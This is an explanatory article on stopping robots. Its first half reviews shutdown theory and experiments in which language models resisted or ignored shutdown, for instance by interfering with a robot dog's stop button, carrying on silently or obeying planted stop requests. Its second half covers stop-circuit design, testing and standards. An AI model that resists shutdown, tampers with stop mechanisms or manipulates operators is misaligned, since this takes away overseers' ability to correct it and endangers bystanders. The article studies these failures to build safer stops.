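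In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky job worth 2 on a good day and −50 on a bad day. Good and bad days are equally likely, and only the human knows which kind of day it is. In 10% of robots, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so these robots value the risky job at 54 on a bad day.

A faulty robot always takes the risky job because it expects at least 2 from it on any day, whatever the human says about that day. A faulty robot and a bad day coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 in a game, so the average result is negative. Carey then adds a shutdown command and tries several ways of making the robot follow it.

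| Design | What a faulty robot does | Average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot judges whether to obey | Ignores the command | Loss |
| Obedience is hard-coded | Shuts down | Gain of 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the place where the command works | Avoids that place | Loss |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do the robots without the fault | 0 |
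| The same, with a reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing | Shuts down if avoiding the command costs it 0.01, avoids it if that gains it 0.01 | Gain or loss |

The last row shows a test of utility indifference, which is meant to leave the robot with no preference for or against being interrupted. A difference of 0.01 is enough to give it one. Carey suggests that a robot might gain that much by finding another use for the parts of its shutdown button.

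Carey's examples are artificial, and testing might catch a simple sign error. But people mostly need to stop a robot when something has gone wrong with it, and the fault can be a wrong idea of what people want. Carey therefore argues for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the software is faulty. The safety relay in a hardwired stop is such a module. It deals with the first row of the table but not the third, because a robot can still learn to stay away from anyone who might press the button.

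### Why willingness to shut down is hard to specify

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility for a broader version of this property. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was an agent indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off.

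An agent should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

According to the first theorem, under some mild-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the state it prefers. Suppose a robot expects 10 points from the rest of its shift if it keeps running and 0 if somebody shuts it down. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 50% chance of being shut down, so it expects 5 points. If blocking the button cuts that chance to 10%, it expects 9. It will block the button unless doing so would lose it more than 4 points. If it expected to lose points during the rest of the shift, it would try to get itself shut down instead.

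Only a robot with no preference about whether the button is pressed would leave it alone. The second theorem suggests that such robots are rarely useful, because an agent that can tell good outcomes from bad ones well enough to do a job will often have such a preference.

The third theorem concerns patience, or how much weight a robot gives to later rewards. If the 4 points come 100 steps later, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 will give up about 1.5 points now to protect them, and one with a discount factor of 0.999 will give up about 3.6. Planning a whole shift in advance takes patience, so the robots that plan best also have the strongest incentive to interfere with the button.

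### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Thornley uses the theorems to look for a condition that designers could deliberately violate. One proposal is to train agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths, so they gain nothing by making a future longer. Such an agent would still prefer to do well within a future of any given length. *The Veto Variable* notes that, unlike the off-switch game, this proposal does not require the agent to be uncertain about its goal.

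Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 in gridworlds where agents collect coins and can press a button that postpones their shutdown. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to produce short and long trials about equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. Suppose a trial lasts two steps, but pressing the button adds three more in which to collect coins. An ordinary learner presses the button and takes the extra coins, while the new kind of agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer trial offers. A warehouse robot trained like this might be just as ready to let its battery run flat as to recharge it. Designers would have to exclude ordinary maintenance from the training, and it isn't obvious how they would do that.

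Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show shutdown to be as hard as people claim, because they describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when told to. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe, and considers the existing tests on language models too limited to support it.

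This is a good argument against the view that resistance is inevitable. It helps less with Carey's faulty robot, which misjudges what people want and so may draw the wrong conclusion from the request. A robot that responds well to requests is easier to live with, but designers still have to plan for robots that don't.

Other recent proposals are meant to make deference independent of the robot's main goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of goals that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game with private information. According to *The Oversight Game*, these goals have a strict order of priority. If keeping the off-switch working ranks above the task, no number of task points can make up for blocking the button, so the 4 points in the example above would make no difference.

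The proof defines a working switch as one that leaves the agent off when the human tells it to turn off. On a physical robot, that depends on hardware. If a contactor has welded shut unnoticed, the robot may give top priority to preserving a switch that no longer works.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. It points out that the off-switch game works only for an agent that is already trying to maximise what a human wants, and that nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. Converting the goal avoids that problem, though a robot with a bad goal will still pursue it until somebody intervenes.

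As of September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. It also discusses a less mathematical suggestion from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference stable. Such training is easier to try on a real robot than any of the formal schemes, but it does not guarantee deference in situations unlike those in training.

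### Incentives do not operate the brakes

All these results are about what a robot has reason to do. They assume that the stop command arrives, takes effect and leaves the robot in an acceptable state. In the off-switch game, being switched off is a single outcome worth 0, but switching off a drone in flight or a walking humanoid can be much worse. The theorems also don't cover stuck contacts, lost radio messages or stopping distances.

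The designer needs both a reliable stop circuit and a robot with no reason to avoid being stopped. For a warehouse robot, the designer can freeze the controller before the robot starts work, record forced stops as "stand still" in any data used for retraining, and mount the fixed buttons where the robot cannot block them. The designer can also compare the robot's routes past people who carry a remote with those past people who don't. If the robot keeps further away from people with remotes, it has probably learned to avoid being stopped, whichever algorithm the designer used.

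## Keeping the stop outside a language model's reach

The designer of a robot that runs on a language model usually gets the model from another company and cannot change how it was trained. The designer can still choose which parts of the robot the model's output affects. It should not affect the stop, and an experiment with a robot dog shows what can happen when it does.

### From camera images to movement

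*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes how a robot controlled by a language model works. The model receives a request, such as "clean the kitchen", together with data from the robot's sensors, and writes a plan. Other software translates the plan into commands, scripts or motor signals, which the hardware carries out. The sensors report the result, and the model plans the next step.

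Some designers limit the model to a short list of commands. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, used this approach to control a small robot arm with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before each movement, the model received pictures from two cameras, the positions of the arm's joints and the instruction. It could reply with new joint positions, report that it had finished, or give up.

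Other designers let the model write whole programs. *Adaptive Code Generation for Controlling Robots* (Flerlage, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that explores and identifies objects. A person states an intention, and the system writes code, runs it and adapts it as the surroundings change.

A language model that can only choose commands from a menu can send a bad joint position, but it cannot open a file on the robot's computer. If the model can write and run code there, it can do whatever the computer's permissions allow, which may include changing the software that stops the robot.

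### Four places for a stop

| Where the stop is | What happens when someone uses it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model reads a request to stop and chooses its next action | The model understanding the request and obeying it |
| In software the model can edit | A program halts the robot | The model leaving that program alone |
| In a separate process | A program with its own permissions halts the robot | The permissions being correct and the computer still working |
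| In the power circuit | Contactors cut the motors' power | Sound wiring, and a robot that is safe without power |

A stop command in the prompt is also slow. If the model takes three seconds to choose each action, a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 4.5 metres before the model responds.

A separate safety process can prevent only the dangers it is designed to check for. Grover's arm had separate software that limited movements that were too fast or out of range, but nothing checked whether the task itself was dangerous. In 15 trials, Grover gave the model harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted all of them and completed four, giving up only when it had trouble handling the objects.

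When Grover showed the same model the opening pictures from those trials and asked whether it would carry out the instructions, it declined all 15. It also agreed to all 15 harmless instructions. Asking first is therefore an easy and useful check, although Grover did not test it on dangers that arise partway through a task. The contrast with the trials is also a reason not to rely on a model's assurance that it would obey a stop, because its answer in conversation may not match what it does while controlling an arm.

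### The robot dog

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies the behaviour of AI agents. The researchers gave a language model control of a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. It received pictures from the dog's camera and sent movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

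Palisade Research reported on 12 February 2026 that the model saw a person press the button and then interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the simulation figure fell to 2 in 100.

The physical robot was tested in only 10 trials, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. That range includes the simulated result, so the lower rate does not show that the model behaved better in the real world.

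The red button, which looked like an emergency stop, depended on software that the model could access. It also took effect only at the next action, which gave the model a chance to respond. A button wired to contactors would have cut the power within a fraction of a second, whatever the model did.

Explicit instructions clearly helped, but a 2% failure rate still means one missed stop in every 50 presses. That is twice what SIL 2 allows even for a rarely used safety function. The failures may also cluster in particular situations, such as when the robot has nearly finished its task.

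### The earlier experiments in text

Palisade had already studied shutdown without a robot. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models, releasing the results in September 2025 and publishing them in a journal in 2026. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and carried on.

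According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message asked them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced the rate to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

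Grok 4 had the study's highest rate of interfering with shutdown, 97%, despite an instruction not to interfere, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Thorstad objects that the problem lies largely with this one model, and that the study used a single task in which carrying on did no significant harm. These are fair objections to a general claim about AI, but they are less reassuring to someone whose robot runs on Grok 4.

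### Unclear priorities or self-preservation

Google DeepMind's 2025 analysis *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that it was mostly unclear to the models which instruction took priority. The user had asked them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing.

If the models resist shutdown because they value their own survival, they should still resist when the instructions are clear, when they have no work left to do, and especially when they face permanent replacement. If unclear priorities cause the resistance, it should disappear in all three cases.

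The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Trials in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

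The failures in the first row are less serious than they look, because the researchers counted anything except immediate acceptance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. They also found that the model sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept the shutdown. The clearer instructions specified what to do as well as what took priority.

In 500 trials each, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the last three conditions. This is strong evidence that unclear instructions caused most of the resistance in this test. But a model that complied in all 1,000 trials could still resist about 0.3% of the time. Google DeepMind does not rule out a weak preference for survival, and warns that resistance could return in a different setting. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often treated the shutdown as a possible trick or hidden puzzle, so the test is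 a poor guide to how it would behave if the shutdown seemed real.

One reader of the analysis proposed a third explanation. A model may infer that staying on helps it finish almost any task, but give explicit instructions more weight. Clear instructions would then prevent it from resisting shutdown, but the same reasoning could lead to other unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Similarly, in the off-switch gridworld, a program with no goal of staying on still learned to disable its interruptions. On this view, a model resists shutdown when its priorities are unclear, and it does so because staying on is useful for its task.

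The robot dog results fit either of the last two explanations. Most of the resistance disappeared when the researchers told the model to allow shutdown, which is what we would expect if the model was trying to finish its patrol. The two remaining cases of resistance could come from imperfect wording or from something else, and two cases are too few to tell which.

### A small replication

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated both text experiments on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 trials when instructed to allow it, and in none when given instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

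The replication used Palisade's own code and measure of resistance, so it shows that the clearer instructions work outside Google DeepMind's version of the test. But it covered only one model, and a true resistance rate of up to about 3% could still produce no resistance in 100 trials. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model and instruction. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the set-ups may have differed in some important way.

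BlueDot also notes that models in Palisade's tests resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever sets up the model) than when it was in the user's message. A robot's maker would naturally put a safety rule in the system prompt, because the user only supplies the task. The low rates for o3 and GPT-5 came from instructions in the user's message, so a robot's maker should not count on rates that low.

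### Newer models and stop requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. The researchers inserted a request to stop at different points in records of AI agents doing programming work, then asked each model to respond. The test measures whether a model obeys a request, not whether it interferes with a shutdown mechanism.

A model may have a good reason to ignore such a request, because an attacker could have planted it. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature that proved the request came from the operator. Across 63,000 tests with this check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases on every set.

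The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another in which they hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models had to read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Ignored genuine request, with signature check | Ignored genuine request, without check | Obeyed planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
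| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models face the same trade-off between missed and false stops as a speech recogniser. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but almost never obeyed a planted one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did roughly the reverse.

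The signature check greatly reduced missed stops for most models, but it would be little help with a stop shouted in a warehouse, because a shout has no signature to check.

In a set of recorded conversations with real software developers, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender was not the only cause. Some models replied that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Others agreed to stop but used the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. One model treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry.

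Without the signature check, 77% of failures were silent, meaning the model carried on with its work without announcing a refusal. An operator who relied on such announcements would miss most failures.

These tests involved programming, so the rates may not carry over to robots. They do show that newer models can be very good at obeying stop requests under favourable conditions, but can become much worse when conditions change. Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23% when the signature check was missing.

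### Separating the stop from the model

The cause of resistance matters to the company that trains the model. If the model resists because its priorities are unclear, the company can train it to rank a stop above any task. If the model values staying on for its own sake, clearer instructions may only hide the problem. The robot's designer does not have to settle the cause, because a stop that the model cannot reach works whether the model misunderstands the request, doubts the sender or tries to stay on.

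On the warehouse robot, the language model could run on its own computer and send target positions to a separate motion controller, which would accept them only while the safety controller allowed movement. The stop button, radio remote and speech detector would all connect to the safety controller, bypassing the language model as VoiceGuard's spoken stop does.

Several rules keep this arrangement secure:

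- The model's computer has no permission to change programs or settings on the other two, including the watchdog's timeout.
- The messages that keep the robot running come from the remote, and no program that the model can start is able to send them.
- The model learns about a stop only after the safety controller has acted on it, so it has no chance to respond first.

The model needs a signal that the robot has been stopped. Without one, it may treat the stop as a motor failure and try to fix it. The stop can therefore send information to the model but should accept no commands from it.

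The designer can check the stop by assuming that the model always sends the worst possible command. If the robot would still stop, the designer does not need to predict what the model will do. Clear instructions telling the model to accept a stop are still worth including, because they are easy to add and make the robot easier to work with, but the safety case should not depend on them.

### Pausing, redirecting and undoing

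For AI agents in general, safety researchers increasingly use "interruptibility" to mean that people should be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse what it has done, and that the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. This differs from safe interruptibility, which concerns what a robot learns from being stopped.

Pausing and stopping can both bypass the model, but redirecting usually can't, because the model has to interpret the new instruction and change its plan. If someone tells the warehouse robot to take another aisle, the model may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it. The operator should therefore be able to stop the robot first and redirect it afterwards.

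A monitor can also intervene in stages. When it detects something odd, such as repeated attempts to enter a closed aisle, it could first limit the robot to walking pace, then disable its arm, then halt it and finally cut the power. Mild responses cause little disruption, so the monitor can use them on weak evidence, which reduces unnecessary stops. But pressing the red button should trigger a full stop at once, because the person pressing it may be in danger.

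Actions are much easier to undo in software than in a warehouse. A programming agent can group its changes so that an operator can undo them together. A robot may be able to put a crate back on its shelf, but it cannot reverse an oil spill. Undoing a physical action also requires the robot to move, which may be dangerous after an accident. If the robot has trapped someone's foot, reversing along its path might free the foot or run over it again.

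Automatic reversal suits the robot's digital actions better than its physical ones. Before the stop, the model may have called a lift, reserved an aisle or sent instructions to other robots. Cancelling these is usually safe, although a lift with a person inside should finish its journey. The robot should reverse physical actions only after somebody has looked at the scene.

### Where the separation is still incomplete

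Humanoids are the hardest case because they need working software to stop without falling. In Ding and colleagues' work cell, the stop message passed through an ordinary computer on the robot. If a language model could run its own code on that computer, it might be able to affect the stop. The designer can put the balance and stopping software on a separate computer but cannot replace that software with a switch.

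A model with no access to the stop circuit can still prevent a stop by using the robot's body to block the button or by driving away from the person reaching for it.

A model can also influence the person who decides whether to press the button. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score in their tests. A warehouse robot might report, by mistake or otherwise, that an aisle is clear when it isn't. Operators therefore need a view of the robot that does not come from the model, such as a fixed camera or the scanner's own readings.

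Cutting a robot's power does not stop a model that runs in a distant data centre. The model may keep sending instructions to other robots, or resume the same plan as soon as somebody restarts the stopped robot. The stop should therefore also cancel the model's permission to command other machines, and the restart procedure should discard the old plan. In a busy warehouse, cancelling that permission could halt robots that were working properly, so the designer has to decide which robots each stop should affect.

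A language model that has no access to the stop while the robot is working may still affect it if engineers use the model to maintain the safety controller's software. For example, if they ask an AI programming assistant to reduce false stops, it may lengthen the watchdog's timeout. A person who understands the stop function should approve every such change, even when the assistant is a different model from the one that drives the robot.

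## Testing the override and meeting the rules

Preventing the controller from interfering with the stop removes one source of failure, but someone still has to test whether the finished robot stops. The procedure below uses the warehouse robot with an arm as an example, and most of it applies to other robots.

If the override fails during a test, the robot will keep moving, so people should stay out of its way and a dummy should take the place of any bystander. The tester also needs a second way to cut the power. A legged robot should be tethered to an overhead crane with a slack line, which will catch it if it falls but won't help it balance.

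### Deciding what counts as a pass

The tester first needs a written description of what the robot should do if stopped at each stage of its task. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. Gill-Lakhowal says automation teams should define approved exit states, the conditions in which a robot may leave an unfinished task.

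A factory may already have defined ways for its equipment to stop or hold. PackML, a set of standard operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals, both include them. A valve may also have a fail position that it moves to when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking how much of the robot's work these definitions cover. They may well not cover a gripper that is halfway through handing someone a crate.

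Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. If a customer cancels an order while the robot is carrying it, delivering the crate would still be safe, but the robot no longer has permission to do it. Since nobody is in danger, the robot can finish a movement that would be awkward to abandon. The table gives possible exit states for both situations.

| Stage of the task | Someone presses the emergency stop | Someone withdraws permission |
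|---|---|---|
| Driving with a crate | Brakes in the aisle, gripper shut | Pulls in at the side, then stops |
| Lowering a crate onto a shelf | Arm still, gripper shut | Puts the crate down, then stops |
| Pulling a crate off a shelf | Arm still, gripper shut | Pushes the crate back, then stops |

The stop in the last column keeps the robot moving for longer, so it suits only non-urgent withdrawals. If the robot cannot tell which kind of stop somebody meant, it should treat the request as an emergency.

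### Stopping the robot at random points

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's behavior to the approved exit plan. The same method works for an emergency stop. A computer picks a random moment in the task, and a small motor presses the real button. Triggering the stop in software would be easier, but it would not test the button's contacts.

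For each trial, the tester records how long the robot took to come to rest, how far it travelled and the state it ended in. Timing should run from the press until the load has stopped swinging. Gill-Lakhowal would also document how quickly the withdrawal reached the actuators (the motors and valves that move the machine), who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout. If the robot stopped late, the tester can use these records to tell whether the message was slow or somebody approved a slow exit.

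Random timing keeps the tester from always choosing convenient moments, but it can miss a short stage of the task. If the crate is half on the shelf for 2% of the task, 20 random stops have a 67% chance of missing that stage. The tester would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Adding a deliberate stop at that stage to the random ones is much quicker.

For industrial arms, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-1) includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. A buyer can ask the maker for those measurements and compare them with the robot's stopping performance on site.

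### The worst posture and load

A robot arm is hardest to stop when it is stretched out, fully loaded and moving fast. A crate held 1 metre from the shoulder joint has four times the rotational inertia of the same crate held at 0.5 metres. With the same turning speed and an equally strong brake, the arm takes four times as long to stop, and the crate travels eight times as far because it is also twice as far from the joint. These figures ignore the arm's own weight, but a test with the arm folded would still be far too easy.

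Downhill slopes also increase the base's braking distance. The warehouse robot needs 0.75 metres to brake on a level floor. With the same braking force, it would need about 1.1 metres on a ramp that drops 5 centimetres per metre.

The EU's Machinery Regulation generally requires lifting machinery to be tested with 110% of its maximum load while moving and 125% while stationary. For a robot rated to lift 20 kilograms, those loads are 22 and 25 kilograms. The moving test normally takes place at the machine's rated speed. If the machine can make several movements at once, the tester has to use the least favourable conditions, generally by combining the movements. For the warehouse robot, that would mean driving, turning and lowering the crate at the same time.

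The equivalent test for a humanoid is stopping it in mid-step with a load in its hands, because published stopping studies show that the phase of the step affects how soon the robot can stop.

### Cutting the link and disabling parts

The tester should next cut the radio link while the robot is moving at full speed, first by switching off the remote and then by carrying it out of range. A third test should block only some of the messages, because a poor link can cause different faults from a dead one. The robot should stop within the watchdog's timeout each time. When the tester restores the link with the joystick pushed forward, the robot should stay where it is.

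After that, the tester introduces one fault at a time.

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| One of the button's two circuits disconnected | The robot stops and will not restart |
| One circuit bridged, so that it stays live | The button still stops the robot, which then will not restart |
| One contactor held closed | The button still stops the robot, which then will not restart |
| Robot's main computer switched off | The robot stops |
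| Scanner unplugged | The robot stops |
| Microphone unplugged | The robot stops or reports the fault within a stated time |

The Machinery Regulation also requires that a steering failure not affect the safety of autonomous mobile machinery. The tester can disconnect the steering during a turn and check that the robot still stops before it reaches an obstacle.

Testing one fault at a time doesn't reveal problems that affect several parts together. Gradually lowering the supply voltage is a useful additional test, because a computer that shuts down cleanly when it loses power may behave unpredictably when the voltage is too low.

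To test the worst case for a learned controller or a language model, the tester can replace it with a short program that always commands full speed ahead. The robot should still stop every time the tester triggers the override.

### Repeating the reset

A robot that stops properly can still hurt someone when it restarts. The tester should release the button, check that nothing moves, and then give the start command, many times over. It's also worth doing things in the wrong order:

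- holding the start button down while releasing the emergency stop
- switching the robot off and on again with the emergency stop still pressed
- releasing one of two pressed buttons
- pushing the arm to a new position by hand before restarting

The last of these catches a fault that is easy to overlook. If the controller still has the old target in memory, the arm may jump back to its earlier path as soon as the power returns.

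### Counting false stops in ordinary work

The frequency of false stops depends on the site, so the tester should count them over ordinary shifts, with the usual people, noise and radio traffic. The tester should also log the time and place of each one and which device triggered it.

Counting false stops for a few days gives only a rough estimate of their rate. Four in 80 hours is one every 20 hours, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every 8 hours to one every 73. A robot with no false stops in 80 hours might still average one every 27 hours.

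Tests for false stops must use the same settings as tests for missed stops. Otherwise a supplier could set a speech detector's threshold low when testing whether it hears people shout "stop", set it high when counting false stops, and report two good results that the robot cannot achieve together.

### What happened to the load

After each stop, the tester should check what the robot did with whatever it was holding. Under the Machinery Regulation, lifting machinery must not let a load creep dangerously or fall unexpectedly, even if the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine.

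A suction gripper with a small leak may hold a crate for ten minutes after its pump stops and then drop it, so the tester should leave the load hanging for as long as it might take someone to arrive and secure it. That could be an hour on a night shift. If the robot was holding a drill or a heat gun, the tool has to stop too.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot misses a fraction p of its stop commands. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper limit for p to be the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

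p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 20 trials without a failure, as in the VoiceGuard tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 14%. For larger numbers of trials, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials, so 300 trials without a failure give a limit of about 1%. If some trials fail, the tester needs more trials to support the same claim.

| Failures seen | Trials to show under 10% | Trials to show under 1% | Trials to show under 0.1% |
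|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | About 6,300 |

At two minutes each, 3,000 trials take 100 hours. That is practical when a motor presses the button, but much harder when the robot is a humanoid that may fall or when volunteers have to shout.

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and represent real use. If one person says "stop" 3,000 times, the result is weak evidence that the robot will respond to anyone else's voice. If the engineers change the robot after a failure, they need to restart the count from zero.

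Selective reporting is another problem. A robot that misses 5% of stops has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a miss. If a laboratory runs three such series and reports only the best, the chance of reporting no misses rises to 74%. A buyer should ask how many trials the laboratory ran in total.

Trials cannot realistically show that a stop function meets the failure rates in machinery standards. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d, would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 robots could accumulate those hours in 125 days, but hours in which nobody presses the button are poor evidence because they would not reveal a stuck contact. The robots would also be working around people before anyone knew whether their stop functions met the limit.

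Certification therefore depends mainly on the circuit's design and component data, as in the PFHD sum for the Siemens emergency stop. Testing can show that the builder followed the design and that the circuit detects the faults it should. A humanoid's balancing software has no component data, so trials provide most of the available evidence. After 3,000 trials, it would be more honest to claim a failure rate of "under 0.1% per stop" than a SIL.

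Testing also has to continue after delivery. If a hidden fault develops at a rate λ and somebody tests the button at intervals of T hours, the average chance that the button is already dead is about

λT/2

If an emergency stop develops a hidden fault once per million hours on average, the chance that it will fail when needed averages about 0.4% with yearly testing and 0.04% with monthly testing. Pressing the button once a month takes little effort, so it is hard to justify testing it only once a year.

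### Signs of a poor override

Some problems are easier to find by watching a robot at work than by testing it. If staff have taped over a scanner or bridged a switch with a wire, the likely reason is frequent false stops. Reprimanding staff will not fix the false stops, and may lead them to hide the next bypass better.

Another sign is an emergency stop that staff use as an ordinary off switch. The log will show presses clustered at the end of each shift. This wears out the contactors and brakes. People also learn to assume that a pressed red button means somebody has gone home, so they may not come to help if they see one after an accident.

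The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 addresses this by requiring a normal stop, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells safety-engineering software. The normal stop is for occasions such as the end of a shift, and it must halt the robot safely, for example without letting go of the load. It is meant partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, but it will probably do so only if it is just as easy to reach, and not three menus deep on a tablet when the emergency stop is a red button beside the door.

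Unexplained stops are also a warning sign, because they can teach operators to reset the robot without checking the cause. A robot that halts for no known reason 20 times a shift will do so 5,000 times over a year of 250 shifts, so its operators may be in the habit of resetting it by the time a stop has a serious cause.

An automatic restart is the most dangerous sign if it follows a stop that a person triggered. It can be acceptable after a protective stop if the safeguard can detect when the area is clear. An inspector can check this by stepping into the scanner's field, then crouching where the scanner may not detect them, with someone else ready at the emergency stop.

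### Which standard covers which robot

The rules depend on the type of robot and where it works. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, but the European Commission can list one as a harmonised standard. If a maker follows a listed standard, its machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their work cells | Published February 2025, harmonised 7 September 2026 |
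| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | In use, with a revised draft from June 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, but not directly to machinery |

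ISO 10218-2 now assigns a default reliability level to each safety function, according to IBF Solutions. An emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1, and a protective stop needs PL d or SIL 2. The lower level for the emergency stop fits its role as a backup. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

ISO 10218 is listed as a harmonised standard under the outgoing Machinery Directive, so a buyer ordering a robot for delivery after 20 January 2027 should ask whether the Commission has also listed it under the new regulation. A designer working to ISO 10218-1 follows it wherever it differs from a more general standard such as ISO 13850.

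ISO 10218-1 does not cover the warehouse robot's moving base, but ISO 3691-4 may. The revised draft of ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 9 September 2026. According to the draft's Danish listing, its scope gives automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots and "tunnel tuggers" as examples of driverless trucks. Wheeled industrial robots that do not count as trucks will come under ISO 26058-1, which is still a working draft.

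Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids in factories. ISO explained in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

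In June 2026 the draft standard was at stage 30.20, in which the committee comments on a draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers decide how to achieve them. That would allow different ways of stopping a humanoid but leave inspectors more to judge for themselves.

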